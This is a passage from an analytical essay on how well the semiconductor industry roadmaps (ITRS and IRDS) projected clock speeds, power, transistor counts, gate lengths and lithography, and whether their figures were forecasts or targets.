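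Some evidence supported that assumption. The contributors cited advances in circuits and processor design since 2001, which suggested that the shortest achievable cycle was 10 to 12 delays. Some processors of 2003 and 2004 did get down to about 12, according to the National Research Council figures. The 2001 contributors' practical minimum of 14 to 16 delays had turned out to be too high, and it was dropped from the list of reasons. But the new figure described only the shortest cycle that designers could build. Cooling the resulting chip might still be too expensive, and such a short cycle might not improve performance enough to justify the power it used.

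The same list in the ITRS chapter included a new item about heat: the limits of affordable packaging discouraged very deep pipelines. This was the right consideration, but the contributors gave it only as a reason why the cycle would stop getting shorter. They did not use it to calculate how fast the clock could run.

The roadmap's estimate of the power problem shrank between 2001 and 2003. The 2001 edition said that existing design techniques would exceed package power limits by more than 20 times, while the 2003 edition put the excess at nearly 4 times. Most of the difference could come from a change in expected cooling. In the 2001 chapter, packages reach 50 watts per square centimetre with forced air by the end of the roadmap period, and in the 2003 chapter they reach 200. Neither figure matches the main tables, which in the 2003 edition allow a high-performance chip 300 watts in 2018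 on an area of 310 square millimetres, or about 97 watts per square centimetre.

### Voltage and power no longer fitted the clock

The editions also projected the supply voltage and the maximum power of a high-performance processor with a heat sink. These projections make the problem with the clock speed figures easier to see.

| | Supply voltage, 2010 | Supply voltage, 2016 | Maximum power, 2010 | Maximum power, 2016 |
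|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 0.6 V | 0.4 V | 218 W | 288 W |
| 2003 edition | 1.0 V | 0.8 V | 218 W | 288 W |
| 2005 edition | 1.0 V | 0.8 V | 198 W | 198 W |

The 2001 ITRS still projected that voltage would fall quickly, from 1.1 volts that year to 0.4 in 2016. This was already slightly less ambitious than the 1999 edition, whose lowest target was 0.3 volts by 2014. The large change came in 2003, when the ITRS tables moved the date for 0.5-volt processors from 2013, as projected in the 2001 edition, to some time after 2018. By 2003 the contributors had largely accepted that voltage would no longer fall in step with transistor size, which is the part of Dennard scaling that failed.

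The 2003 edition projected twice the voltage for 2016 that the 2001 edition had, which multiplies the energy of each switch by four. That should have lowered the projected clock frequency, but the 2003 edition raised it by 38 percent. Together, the two changes mean the same chip would need about 5.5 times as much switching power. But the maximum power stayed at 288 watts, and the number of transistors on a high-performance processor stayed at 8.8 billion.

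In 2005 the contributors reduced the maximum power to 198 watts for every year from 2008, again without changing the clock speed. As a result, the power budget for 2016 now covered only about an eighth as much switching per cycle as in the 2001 edition. This rough calculation leaves out leakage, which would further reduce the power available for switching. Designers could make up some of the difference, for example by switching off idle parts of the chip, but the 2001 figures already depended on large savings of that kind.

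A limit on total chip power was thus in the roadmap's tables by 2005. It just had no effect on the row above it.

### Real clocks stalled before the 2005 edition

The evidence against the 2005 edition's clock figures was public before the edition came out. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Prescott version of the Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk, and turned to dual-core processors. That October it dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already announced.

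A year later, Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* still described 4 GHz as a barrier that nobody could cross with acceptable heat. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 670 remained Intel's fastest chip by clock frequency. The article explained that a chip giving off 130 watts needs an expensive cooling system that is hard to sell in the mass market, and that two slower cores spread the heat better.

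The 2005 edition nevertheless repeats the 2003 clock figures exactly for every year that both cover, and extends them to 73.1 GHz in 2020. According to a footnote in the ITRS tables, the contributors assumed a clock cycle of 12 inverter delays from 2007 onwards. They expected transistor delay to shrink by about 14.7 percent a year, so frequency would grow by about 17.2 percent a year (1 ÷ (1 − 0.147) ≈ 1.172). Before this growth began, the clock had to rise by 78 percent in two years, from 5.2 GHz in 2005 to 9.3 GHz in 2007.

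The first column was already wrong. It gives 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, 37 percent more than Intel's fastest processor at the time, which anyone could have checked against a price list. The oldest projection in the comparison, the 4.15 GHz for 2005 that Design & Reuse reports from the 1999 edition, was only 9 percent too high, so two later rounds of revision had made the forecast for 2005 worse.

Intel was still raising its clock frequencies at the time of the 2003 revision, so that revision is easier to defend than leaving the figures unchanged in 2005. By then, the working group on chip design had named power consumption as one of the critical challenges for designers, in the same executive summary that contains the clock table.

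In November 2005, a speaker at an industry conference in Antwerp was already predicting that limits on power would allow clock speeds only to double or triple over the next 10 to 14 years, which is between 5 and 12 percent a year. The speaker contrasted the expected growth in theoretical clock frequencies with the slower growth in cooling capacity. De Maesschalck (2005) passed on a report of the talk in *Clock speeds will only double, triple in next 10-14 years*. A second-hand account of a single talk is weak evidence of what most engineers believed, but it does show that someone could reach roughly the growth rate of the 2007 edition two years earlier by starting from power instead of transistor speed.

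### The 2007 revision

In 2007 the roadmap's contributors added power to the clock model. According to the passages that Nickel quotes, they started from 4.7 GHz in 2007, also the top speed of IBM's new POWER6 server processor, and let the clock speed rise by a factor of at most 1.25 per generation. With a generation every three years, that is just under 8 percent a year. They said they made the change because clock frequencies had recently slowed and designers would have to trade speed against power.

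This reduced the projection for 2016 from 39.7 GHz to 9.4 GHz, a factor of 4.2. The lower starting point and the slower growth each contributed a factor of roughly two.

Slides from a 2008 workshop of the Japanese roadmap group, STRJ, show that the 2007 edition kept the target of making transistors 17 percent faster every year, but now assumed that designers would use less than half of that improvement to raise the clock. If transistors were as fast as the 2005 edition had assumed, a processor at 4.7 GHz would have about 24 inverter delays in each cycle instead of 12, and this number would grow over time. The *CPU DB* data on later processors confirm that this was a realistic picture of what designers were starting to do.

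Sources on this episode give the power limit as 120, 130 or 200 watts, because they are describing different things:

- **120 watts** is the level at which, according to the 2007 contributors, the maximum power of real processors had stabilised, owing to the cost of packages and cooling and to concerns about reliability.
- **130 watts** is the maximum in the 2001 edition for a high-performance processor of that year. It matches the National Research Council's limit for air cooling.
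- **200 watts** is the ceiling on affordable power that the 2007 contributors used when they explained the slower growth of the clock. It is nearly the same as the 198 watts in the 2005 tables.

The 2007 edition thus contains two of these figures, one for the processors of the day and a more generous one for future chips.

### How well Nickel's comparison holds up

Nickel's main finding is correct. The clock projections in the 2001, 2003 and 2005 editions were far too high, and the large downward revision came in 2007. The original tables also show that the projections rose substantially in the 2003 edition.

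Nickel also observes that the limit on total power joined the list of reasons for slower clocks only in 2007. That is true of power as a numerical limit on the clock, but the 2003 list already mentioned heat as an argument against very deep pipelines, and the 2001 and 2003 chapters both discussed the power problem at length under a separate heading. The contributors knew about the problem, and their mistake was to leave it out of the calculation for six years.

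The main revision to the supply voltage projections came in 2003, when the figure for 2010 went from 0.6 to 1.0 volts. Nickel says that these projections, like those for the clock, became much more pessimistic in 2007, but the original documents do not support this. The STRJ slides give 1.1 volts for 2007 and about 0.9 for 2012, the same as in the 2005 edition. The order of events therefore differs from Nickel's account, since the contributors gave up on rapid voltage scaling in 2003 and raised their clock projections in the same edition.

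Later editions lowered the projected growth rate again. Nickel reports about 4 percent a year in the 2011 edition, though the contributors had also changed how they measured the clock, so the absolute figures are hard to compare. At 17 percent a year, clock frequency doubles in a little over four years, at 8 percent in nine, and at 4 percent in about eighteen. Even the 4 percent forecast proved too high. The rated clock of Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chips rose from 3.6 GHz in 2010 to 4.0 GHz in 2016, less than 2 percent a year.

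## What else did the roadmaps get right and wrong?

The 2001 ITRS projected that the largest logic chip of 2016 would hold 16.3 billion transistors. Nvidia's P100, on sale that year, held about 15 billion. The roadmap also projected transistor gates 9 nanometres long by 2016, but the gates in real chips were about twice that length. It projected that factories would by then be using 450-millimetre silicon wafers, which the industry never adopted.

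### The 2001 edition against 2016

The 2001 edition is a good one to score because all 15 years it covers have passed. Its main tables, in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001), range from wafer size to the cost of a transistor. The outcomes below are for leading manufacturers.

| Quantity | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (DRAM) half-pitch | 22 nm in 2016 | About 18 nm in 2016 |
| Logic half-pitch | 22 nm in 2016 | 26 nm at Intel, from 2014 |
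| Transistors on the largest logic chip | 16.3 billion in 2016 | 15 billion |
| Transistors on a high-end processor | 8.8 billion in 2016 | 7.2 billion (Intel's 22-core server chip) |
| Area of that processor | 310 mm² throughout | 456 mm² |
| Largest printable chip | From 800 down to 572 mm² by 2007 | Still 858 mm² |
| Capacity of a standard memory chip | 64 gigabits in 2016 | 8 gigabits |
| Gate length | 9 nm in 2016 | About 20 nm |
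| High-κ gate insulator | About 2005 | 2007 |
| Metal gate | About 2007 | 2007 |
| FinFET-type transistor | About 2007 | 2012 |
| Successor to optical lithography | About 2010 | 2019 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2013 | Never adopted |
| Cost per transistor | Down 29% a year | Down, at a rate chipmakers do not publish |

### Transistor counts and chip sizes

Around 2000, the roadmaps were usually too pessimistic. The 1994 edition assumed that half-pitch would shrink to 0.7 of its value every three years. Starting from 350 nanometres in 1995, that schedule reaches 130 nanometres in 2004. Manufacturers took two years per node and reached 130 nanometres in 2001. The 2001 edition projected a return to the three-year pace, which was close to correct for half-pitch.

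Transistor counts were close to the projections even where the details behind those projections were wrong. The P100's densest wiring had a half-pitch of 32 nanometres, which the 2001 tables had scheduled for 2013. The tables pair that half-pitch with about 14 million transistors per square millimetre, but the P100 had nearly 25 million. The roadmap's contributors saw almost no room to improve the layout of logic, but the P100's designers packed the circuits far more tightly than expected.

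Intel's server chip had only about 16 million transistors per square millimetre, little more than half of the 28.5 million in the tables. It made up most of the shortfall in total transistors by being almost 50 percent larger than projected. Manufacturers can fit more transistors on a chip by shrinking them, arranging them better or making the chip bigger.

Chips could grow because the field that lithography machines print did not shrink as the contributors had projected. A machine prints one rectangular field at a time, and a chip normally has to fit inside it. The contributors thought large fields were becoming too expensive and projected a cut to 572 square millimetres, which different pages of the summary date to 2003, 2004 or 2007. The P100, at 610 square millimetres, would not have fitted. The standard field is still 26 by 33 millimetres, according to an equipment maker's article in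 Chip Scale Review (2024), although the newest machines halve it.

Memory manufacturers reached the projected half-pitch on time but did not make the projected chip. The tables projected a 64-gigabit chip of 238 square millimetres in production in 2016, when the standard chip held 8 gigabits. The contributors had assumed that a memory cell would shrink from six squares to four, each square being one half-pitch on a side, but in 2016 it still took six. Most of the gap, however, came from manufacturers' commercial preference for much smaller chips.

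The contributors also misjudged what designers would do with their transistors. A chart in the 2000 update shows on-chip memory occupying 94 percent of a chip's area by 2014. Designers instead found plenty of uses for logic, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) points out. *Looking to the Future* adds that older projections missed how many separate components, such as memory controllers, would move onto the processor itself.

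### Gate length stalled along with voltage

The projection for gate length fell sharply in 2001. ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001) shows that the projected length for 2005 was 65 nanometres in the 1999 edition, 60 in the 2000 update and 32 in the 2001 edition. The contributors justified the cut by citing manufacturers' and researchers' achievements over the previous two years and the need to keep transistors improving at the historical rate.

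The roadmaps were right about gate length for a few years. Intel's 2005 process had gates of about 35 nanometres. But its 2007 process still had gates of 35 nanometres, when the roadmaps called for 25, and by 2010 gates were about 30 nanometres, when the roadmaps called for about 18.

As a gate gets shorter, the voltage at the far end of the channel interferes more with the barrier that the gate is supposed to control, and leakage rises. A thinner insulator would have restored the gate's control, but the insulator was already as thin as it could be. Gate length therefore stalled for much the same reason as voltage. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, published by Design & Reuse, reports that an early IRDS white paper projected that gate length would level off at around 12 nanometres for this reason, rather than reach 9 nanometres as previously expected.

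### Equivalent scaling was the right call

The foreword to the 2001 edition warns that traditional scaling was beginning to reach the fundamental limits of the materials in ordinary transistors. The contributors expected new materials to extend progress for another five to ten years, with electrical gains similar to those of the past. They called this "equivalent scaling".

As a description of how transistors would improve, this was correct. Chipmakers adopted four changes that the 2001 edition had listed:

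- **Strained silicon** has a slightly stretched or compressed crystal, through which charge moves more easily. The contributors listed it among the challenges for after 2007, but Intel was selling chips that used it by early 2004.
- **High-κ insulators** reached the market in 2007, two years later than projected. The contributors thought low-power chips for portable devices would need them first, but Intel introduced them in processors for PCs and servers.
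- **Metal gates** replaced the older silicon ones in the same Intel chips, in the year the contributors had named.
- **FinFETs** are transistors whose channel stands up as a thin fin, with the gate wrapped around it for better control. The contributors thought this kind of transistor might enter production by about 2007. Intel's first ones went on sale in 2012.

The contributors overestimated the gains from the new materials and transistor shapes. These reduced leakage and let manufacturers keep packing transistors more densely, but they did not bring back the falling voltages that Dennard scaling requires. The foreword does warn that better manufacturing alone would struggle to maintain the historical rate of improvement, and that designers would have to supply part of the improvement.

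### New machines, larger wafers and the cost of a transistor

The roadmap's dates for new factory equipment were much less reliable. The 2001 roadmap predicted that optical lithography would be inadequate from the 45-nanometre node, due in 2010. One candidate to replace it was extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the best optical machines of the 2000s. Chips made with EUV reached volume production in 2019, and IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) lists it as a production technology. The 2001 roadmap also expected lasers with a wavelength of 157 nanometres to come into use before EUV, but the industry abandoned them.

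These errors had little effect on the accuracy of the half-pitch projections because manufacturers found other ways to print fine lines. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, and they printed the densest layers in two or more passes.

No such substitute appeared for the 450-millimetre wafer. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, and a 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300-millimetre one. The contributors expected high-volume production on the larger wafers around 2013, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether manufacturers could grow such large crystals economically.

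The benefit of larger wafers turned out to be small. Speakers at a 2014 industry panel described by Semiconductor Engineering attributed 80 percent of a wafer's cost to tools that process it area by area, so doubling the area roughly doubles the processing time. Only the other 20 percent gets cheaper per chip. Even if that part cost the same for a wafer with 2.25 times the area, the saving per chip would be about 11 percent (0.2 × (1 − 1/2.25)), and every equipment supplier would have had to redesign its machines to achieve it.

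Larger wafers were one way the contributors hoped to keep cutting costs. From 1992 the roadmaps assumed that cost per function would fall by about 25 percent a year, and the 2001 tables use 29 percent. At that rate, the cost of a transistor in a high-end processor would fall 180-fold, from 97 millionths of a cent in 2001 to 0.54 millionths in 2016.

The contributors derived this figure by working back from past selling prices and profit margins to what customers would accept, not from their own technical projections. Multiplying cost per transistor by the number of transistors shows that the cost of making a finished processor, packaged and tested, would have to fall from about $268 in 2001 to $48 in 2016, even though it used the same 310 square millimetres of silicon. At a constant cost per chip, doubling the transistors every three years lowers the cost of each by only 21 percent a year.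 The contributors saw the gap and called for unspecified "alternative productivity enhancements" to close it.

Chipmakers keep their manufacturing costs secret, so outsiders can't score this row as precisely as the others. The roadmaps got the direction right. The early IRDS white paper still describes the cost of a given chip design as falling with each node, and expects this to continue until 2024.

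### When node names stopped measuring anything

Whether manufacturers kept to the half-pitch schedule depends on whether one uses the process name or the chip's measured dimensions. The table gives both for four generations of Intel processors, with the half-pitch of the finest wiring that Intel published as the measurement. Dates that fall between the roadmap's columns are interpolated.

| Intel process | On sale | Date in the 2001 tables for that number | Measured half-pitch | Date in the 2001 tables for that half-pitch |
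|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 2007 | 2010 | 80 nm | 2005 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 2013 | 56 nm | 2008 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 2016 | 40 nm | 2011 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | after 2016 | 26 nm | about 2015 |

Intel was three or four years ahead of the ITRS schedule judging by node names, but judging by measurements it was two years late at first and roughly on time by 2014. Semiconductor Engineering wrote that year that the industry had tended to get new nodes into production ahead of schedule. That was plainly true around 2000, but it is true of these later generations only if they are judged by name.

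By 2001, node names had begun to lose their connection to physical dimensions. The executive summary notes that processor gates were shrinking faster than half-pitch, that some companies were introducing half-steps between nodes, and that parameters that once scaled together were starting to scale at different rates. Later, more of each generation's gain came from better layouts and new transistor shapes, but manufacturers kept multiplying the old name by about 0.7 to advertise a new generation, regardless of how much the wires had shrunk. A figure in IRDS's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) is titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature".

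The gap between process names and physical dimensions is now very wide. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, a set of slides by Samavedam of the Belgian research centre imec, lists the dimensions for current and future processes. At "2 nm", gates repeat every 42 to 45 nanometres and wires every 20 to 22. At "A7", meaning 0.7 nanometres, gates repeat every 36 to 40 nanometres and wires every 13 to 15. Going by the names, A7 would fit about eight times as many transistors in the same area, but the spacing allows only about 1.7 times as many. Tom's Hardware reports that in imec's 2026 roadmap, gate spacing stops shrinking in 2030 but the names continue down to 0.3 nanometres in 2038.

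### Walls that moved

The 1999 edition warned of a red brick wall by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Both warnings were too pessimistic about shrinking. The date changed because the contributors had placed the wall at a particular size, the 100-nanometre node, which manufacturers were due to reach sooner once they sped up. Manufacturers went straight past it, and 90-nanometre processors were on sale by early 2004.

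The warnings were partly right, though. Dennard scaling broke down at about the same node, so the contributors roughly predicted when a major obstacle would arrive, but it limited speed and power much more than size.

Experts had been making a purer version of this mistake about optical lithography for decades. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced its supposed limits through a two-year study of the companies that made the machines, with more than a hundred interviews. Confident predictions that optical lithography would soon be obsolete began in 1977. They rested on a standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

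resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the light-sensitive coating and the rest of the process. Experts thought 240 nanometres was about the shortest usable wavelength and assumed k₁ was 1.

They also had a reason to think lenses could not get much bigger. The depth over which the image stays sharp is 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA², so as NA increases, this depth shrinks faster than the resolution improves. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k₁ at 1, the wavelength cancels out and NA cannot exceed 0.167. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, the resolution limit is then 240 ÷ 0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres.

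Physics determined the formula, but not the values the experts put into it. Nikon and Canon entered the business and built much larger lenses than Western experts had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better coatings and process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. With an NA of 0.5 and a k₁ of 0.5, the same formula gives 240 nanometres. Henderson concludes that the experts had mistakenly treated the limits of the lenses, coatings and users of the time as absolute.

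By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 200 nanometres and expected optical machines to lose their leading role within three or four years. That was also wrong, as machines using 193-nanometre light and water eventually reached an NA of 1.35, and with a k₁ of 0.28 they could print a half-pitch of 40 nanometres in one pass. Resor recalls in a trade magazine that an industry plan had optical lithography ending before 100-nanometre features, but that the plan did not last long. The 2001 roadmap made a similar claim about the 45-nanometre node.

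IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, an effort that according to SemiWiki rested on the false assumption that optical machines would never get below 250 nanometres. Better resolution was also not enough for a rival technology to succeed. Pease notes that electron beams had drawn lines under 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later, yet the programmes to bring them into chip factories failed to displace optical machines.

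The limit on voltage was also a claim about physics, and it held. Unlike the formula for resolution, where engineers could improve all three terms, the formula for leakage let them change only the temperature, and refrigeration was too expensive.

### Projections since 2015

More recent contributors have repeatedly projected that transistors would stop shrinking within a few years. The last ITRS edition led to headlines in 2016 that this would happen in 2021. One of those headlines appears in a link in the blog post *The current development of integrated circuits terminated in 2024* (2016). The early IRDS white paper moved the end of traditional scaling to about 2024.

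Transistors have kept shrinking so far, but much more slowly. According to the forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the densest chips of late 2025 had about 35 percent more transistors per unit area than Apple's M1 of 2020. Doubling every two years would have given nearly six times the M1's density. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown because the M1 was ahead of the trend. Much of the shortfall comes from on-chip memory cells, which have almost stopped shrinking.

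The IRDS projections for half-pitch have been somewhat optimistic. According to Chen (2025), the 2022 edition projected a minimum half-pitch of 10 nanometres for the "2 nm" node, due in 2025. Samavedam's slides give the same figure, but a table in Wccftech of a 2026 industry roadmap lists a minimum wiring pitch of 24 to 26 nanometres at that node, which is a half-pitch of 12 to 13. The later figure deserves more weight because the process existed by then.

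The next steps have slipped much further. In late 2021 the IRDS contributors expected a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in 2028. Four years later they had pushed that date back five years, to 2033, and expected 7 nanometres in 2034.

They attribute the delay partly to advanced packaging and to designing circuits and manufacturing steps together, which have made finer wires less urgent. For example, moving the power supply wiring to the back of the chip makes each circuit smaller without shrinking any of its features. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the area of each device will shrink faster than its finest features, and that stacking will later take over from shrinking. The forum post leaves open whether the delay means progress has plateaued or engineers keep finding easier gains elsewhere.

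Limits on printing such fine lines are probably not the main cause. Existing EUV machines can print the finest lines on the roadmap in two passes, and a new generation with larger optics can image down to 8 nanometres in one. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that Intel received the first of these newer machines in December 2023 and that an improved version passed its acceptance tests in December 2025. Cost could still be an obstacle, as it was for the 450-millimetre wafer.

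### Which quantities the contributors projected well

The roadmaps were most accurate on half-pitch and transistor count, where manufacturers had several ways to reach the same figure and could offset a failure in one with progress in another. They were least accurate on gate length and clock speed, which were limited by leakage and heat. A better layout or a larger chip could not solve either problem.

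New technologies seem to have been delayed longer when more companies had to invest together. A chipmaker could introduce a metal gate or a high-κ insulator largely within its own process, and these arrived on time or two years late. EUV needed new light sources, mirrors, masks and coatings from many suppliers, and it came nine years late. Larger wafers would have required new versions of almost every machine in the factory. This pattern is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish a rule.

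The contributors also went wrong where the outcome depended on what people would choose to buy or build, such as the capacity of a memory chip or the share of a processor used for memory. Price-performance, the usual compute assumption in AI forecasts, has something in common with both the quantities they predicted well and those they predicted badly. Designers have many ways to improve it, as they did with transistor count, but it also depends on power limits, demand and the prices sellers set.

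## Were the roadmap's numbers forecasts or targets, and does it matter?

The roadmap's numbers were both forecasts and targets. Its contributors worked out what chips would have to achieve for past trends to continue, and also described the results as estimates of what would happen. Their role as targets excuses part of the error on clock speed, because a goal 15 years away can be worth publishing even if the industry will probably miss it. But a wrong figure for the current year is still a mistake, as is a clock speed that did not fit the power budget in the same tables.

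### Two descriptions in one document

The introduction to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) supports reading the numbers as targets. The contributors assumed that further shrinking would keep cutting costs and expand the chip market by about 17 percent a year. They wrote the roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law and the other trends. Each number in the tables is therefore a property chips must have by a given year if the trend is to continue. The contributors warned against viewing any number as "on the road to sure implementation".

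The foreword to the same document, however, says the roadmap "predicts the main trends" for the next 15 years. The introduction offers a "best current estimate", though of research needs rather than future products. Other passages are more clearly forecasts. A note under the main tables describes them as best estimates of when manufacturers will introduce each technology, and a passage on production dates refers to "forecasting the earliest introduction" of leading-edge technologies.

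The contributors knew about this ambiguity. In a talk on the 2001 edition, Kahng (2002) listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions within the ITRS. Kahng, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, co-chaired the working group on chip design, which supplied the clock speed figures.

Many readers took the numbers as forecasts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The MANYCORE Revolution* (2009), an article for supercomputer users, calls the ITRS "remarkably accurate in their predictions, until recently" and adds that the end of rising clock speeds surprised even some experts. Sandia National Laboratories charted ITRS figures for clock speed and the number of electrical contacts on a processor as projections. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) reports that government agencies and industry consortia used the roadmap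 to allocate research money, and that academics often justified their papers with the phrase "According to the ITRS".

Even contributors to the roadmap treated its numbers as both forecasts and targets. Chan, Kahng and colleagues write in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* (2014) that the 2011 edition "predicted" a 1000-fold improvement in the processing power of mobile chips by 2021, but in their own chart they label much the same growth rate a requirement.

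A research funder can reasonably use a target, since the money is meant to help reach it, but someone planning software for a future supercomputer needs a forecast of which chips will be on sale.

### What pushed the numbers up

The central committee intended its main tables to offset the working groups' caution, and the ITRS introduction calls this a "top-down business incentive".

There was good reason for such a correction, since experts had repeatedly announced limits to optical lithography that manufacturers then passed, and around 2000 the roadmaps were too pessimistic about half-pitch. But nobody could tell in advance which warnings were mistaken, so a general push against caution would weaken the sound ones too.

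The clock speed figures came from the design group's own model, so the committee does not bear all the blame for them. The design group worked from the same premise, though, and had its own interests. Kahng writes that the group put its industry and research community "first and foremost", and that its work often included advocacy for them. One product of this advocacy was a cost model, which estimated that designing a chip for a portable consumer device cost $25.7 million in 2011 but would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances in design technology since 1993. The model may be a fair measure of what design software is worth, but the group published it partly to persuade funders.

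A clock figure that was too low could have discouraged investment in faster transistors, which many contributors developed or sold. If the figure was too high, much of the harm fell on outsiders who had planned around it. The contributors probably worried more about setting the figure too low than too high.

High targets also caused trouble inside the industry. Kahng recounts that after the design group cut the growth of the clock in 2007, the transistor group could lower its own target from 17 percent more speed a year to 13 percent, which made leakage easier to control. Within a few years the transistor specialists found that even 13 percent could not be met within the leakage limits. The 2001 edition had already noted that treating the clock trend as a requirement led to leaky transistors.

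### The terms that made the power figures balance

Kahng writes that every technology roadmap faces a tension between "roadmapping" and "extrapolation". A roadmap that does not match real products lacks credibility, but unthinking extrapolation is "driving by the rear-view mirror" and can produce absurd projections over 15 years.

In the 2007 revision, the design group recognised a limit on chip power and cut projected growth in clock speed to 8 percent a year. Kahng admits in a footnote that the clock speeds of actual products were already visibly flattening. The contributors avoided projecting zero growth because they feared it would stall innovation in transistors and circuits that other kinds of chips needed. They therefore chose 8 percent partly for its effect on readers, not simply as their best guess about processors.

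Even 8 percent would have exceeded the power limit. A chip's switching power depends on its clock frequency and its activity factor, the average share of clock cycles in which a circuit switches. To keep power flat, the group had to assume that the activity factor would fall by 5 percent a year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic, design-based".

Over 15 years, growth of 8 percent a year multiplies the clock frequency by 3.2 (1.08¹⁵), while a 5 percent annual cut reduces the activity factor to 0.46 of its starting value (0.95¹⁵). Each circuit would therefore switch only about 1.5 times as often per second (3.2 × 0.46). Without the assumed cut, switching power at the end would be about 2.2 times as high (1 ÷ 0.46). Designers can reduce activity, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of a chip. But the group introduced the 5 percent cut because power would otherwise have been too high,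 not because the savings from known techniques added up to that amount.

The 2013 edition added a second term of this kind. Its contributors checked their model against reports from Chipworks, a company that takes chips apart and measures them. Chan and colleagues report that since 2008 transistor density had grown only about 1.6 times per node instead of doubling. The contributors corrected the 2013 half-pitch of the finest wiring from 27 nanometres to 40, as a forecaster should. They then added a factor called "design-based equivalent scaling", which shrinks the modelled area of a chip by 7 percent a year until 2019 and holds it at 0.63 of its unadjusted size from 2020. Chan and colleagues say that such scaling could make up the shortfall if the industry pursued it urgently.

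In a list of requirements, a balancing term tells designers how much they have to contribute, but a forecast that includes one depends on improvements nobody has yet identified arriving on time. The contributors could have shown the difference more clearly, as they did for mobile chips in 2011. A chart from that edition, which Kahng reproduces, projects that power will rise from 3.5 watts to 8.2 by 2026 even if every planned power-saving technique arrives. That is about four times the requirement, which was to stay at about 2 watts. The clock speed table had only one row, so it could not show a gap between what the industry wanted and what its engineers expected.

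### Was Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy?

One defence of publishing targets is that it helps the industry meet them. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came close to agreeing when he described the law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", a remark quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

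The roadmap's targets could plausibly have helped bring about the progress they described. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that Intel left most basic research to others, and that its success encouraged other chipmakers to pass long-range work to equipment suppliers, universities, consortia and governments. A new node needs lithography machines, coatings and masks to be ready at about the same time. A supplier that invests years ahead has to trust that the others will be ready too, and a shared date makes this easier.

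Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore and close associates promoted Moore's law and established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of the whole industry, because Intel depended on other companies' materials and machines. In this account, doing so helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

The memory cell that Kyu traces through successive editions is a good example of coordination working. In 2001 nobody knew how to manufacture the 0.0041-square-micrometre cell due in 2013. Because the problem appeared in the roadmap 12 years ahead, researchers started early and had a solution by 2007. The 2013 edition lists 0.0047 square micrometres for 2013 and 0.0041 for 2014, so the industry was about a year late by its own figures. Kyu finds that such breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years.

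But much of the progress came before the first roadmap, which dates from 1992. The density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and competition can explain much of that pace. Around 1980, American companies tried ambitious new techniques for the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded their previous designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier and took control of that generation. When only a few American companies made such chips, a shared delay would just have postponed the whole generation. Once they had foreign rivals, a company that was late could lose the market for a generation, so it had a strong reason to keep pace whether or not it believed in Moore's law.

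In a 2005 interview, Moore also recalled that probably nobody was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. This fits poorly with Lécuyer's account of the law as a tool designed to drive innovation from early on. But a recollection after 30 years is weak evidence, and Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers at Stanford University as well as on interviews. The case for the law's influence is stronger for the roadmap years than for the 1970s.

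The prediction also kept changing. Moore forecast a doubling every year and then every two years. The target in the early roadmaps was to quadruple memory capacity every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. People called all of these Moore's law, so the law looked more accurate than any single version of it. Around 2000, manufacturers introduced new nodes every two years, although the roadmap had scheduled them every three. Publishing the schedule may have encouraged them to race, since each company knew its rivals' targets, but the resulting pace was not the published one.

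Clock speed is the best test of how much a published target can do. Three full editions of the roadmap projected more than 11 GHz for 2010, with the same organisation, experts and influence over research money behind them as the roadmap's other targets, but clock speeds stalled. Coordination can speed up advances that depend on money and effort, such as a new machine or a better coating. It could not lower the leakage floor, which depends on the chip's temperature, or make customers pay for much more expensive cooling.

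### Dennard's reply

Nickel, who compared the clock figures in different editions of the roadmap, asked several people in the industry whether the 2007 revisions showed that earlier editions had failed to predict the end of rising clock speeds, or only that the contributors had set ambitious targets and kept them until failure was inevitable. Most of the replies explained the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to say how much had been wishful thinking. He added that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" and that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

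Dennard's remark helps to explain why sensible people would plan around numbers they doubted. Suppose a supplier loses an amount C if it prepares for a new generation that never comes, and an amount L if the generation comes and it is not ready. If p is the probability that the generation arrives, preparing is the better choice when

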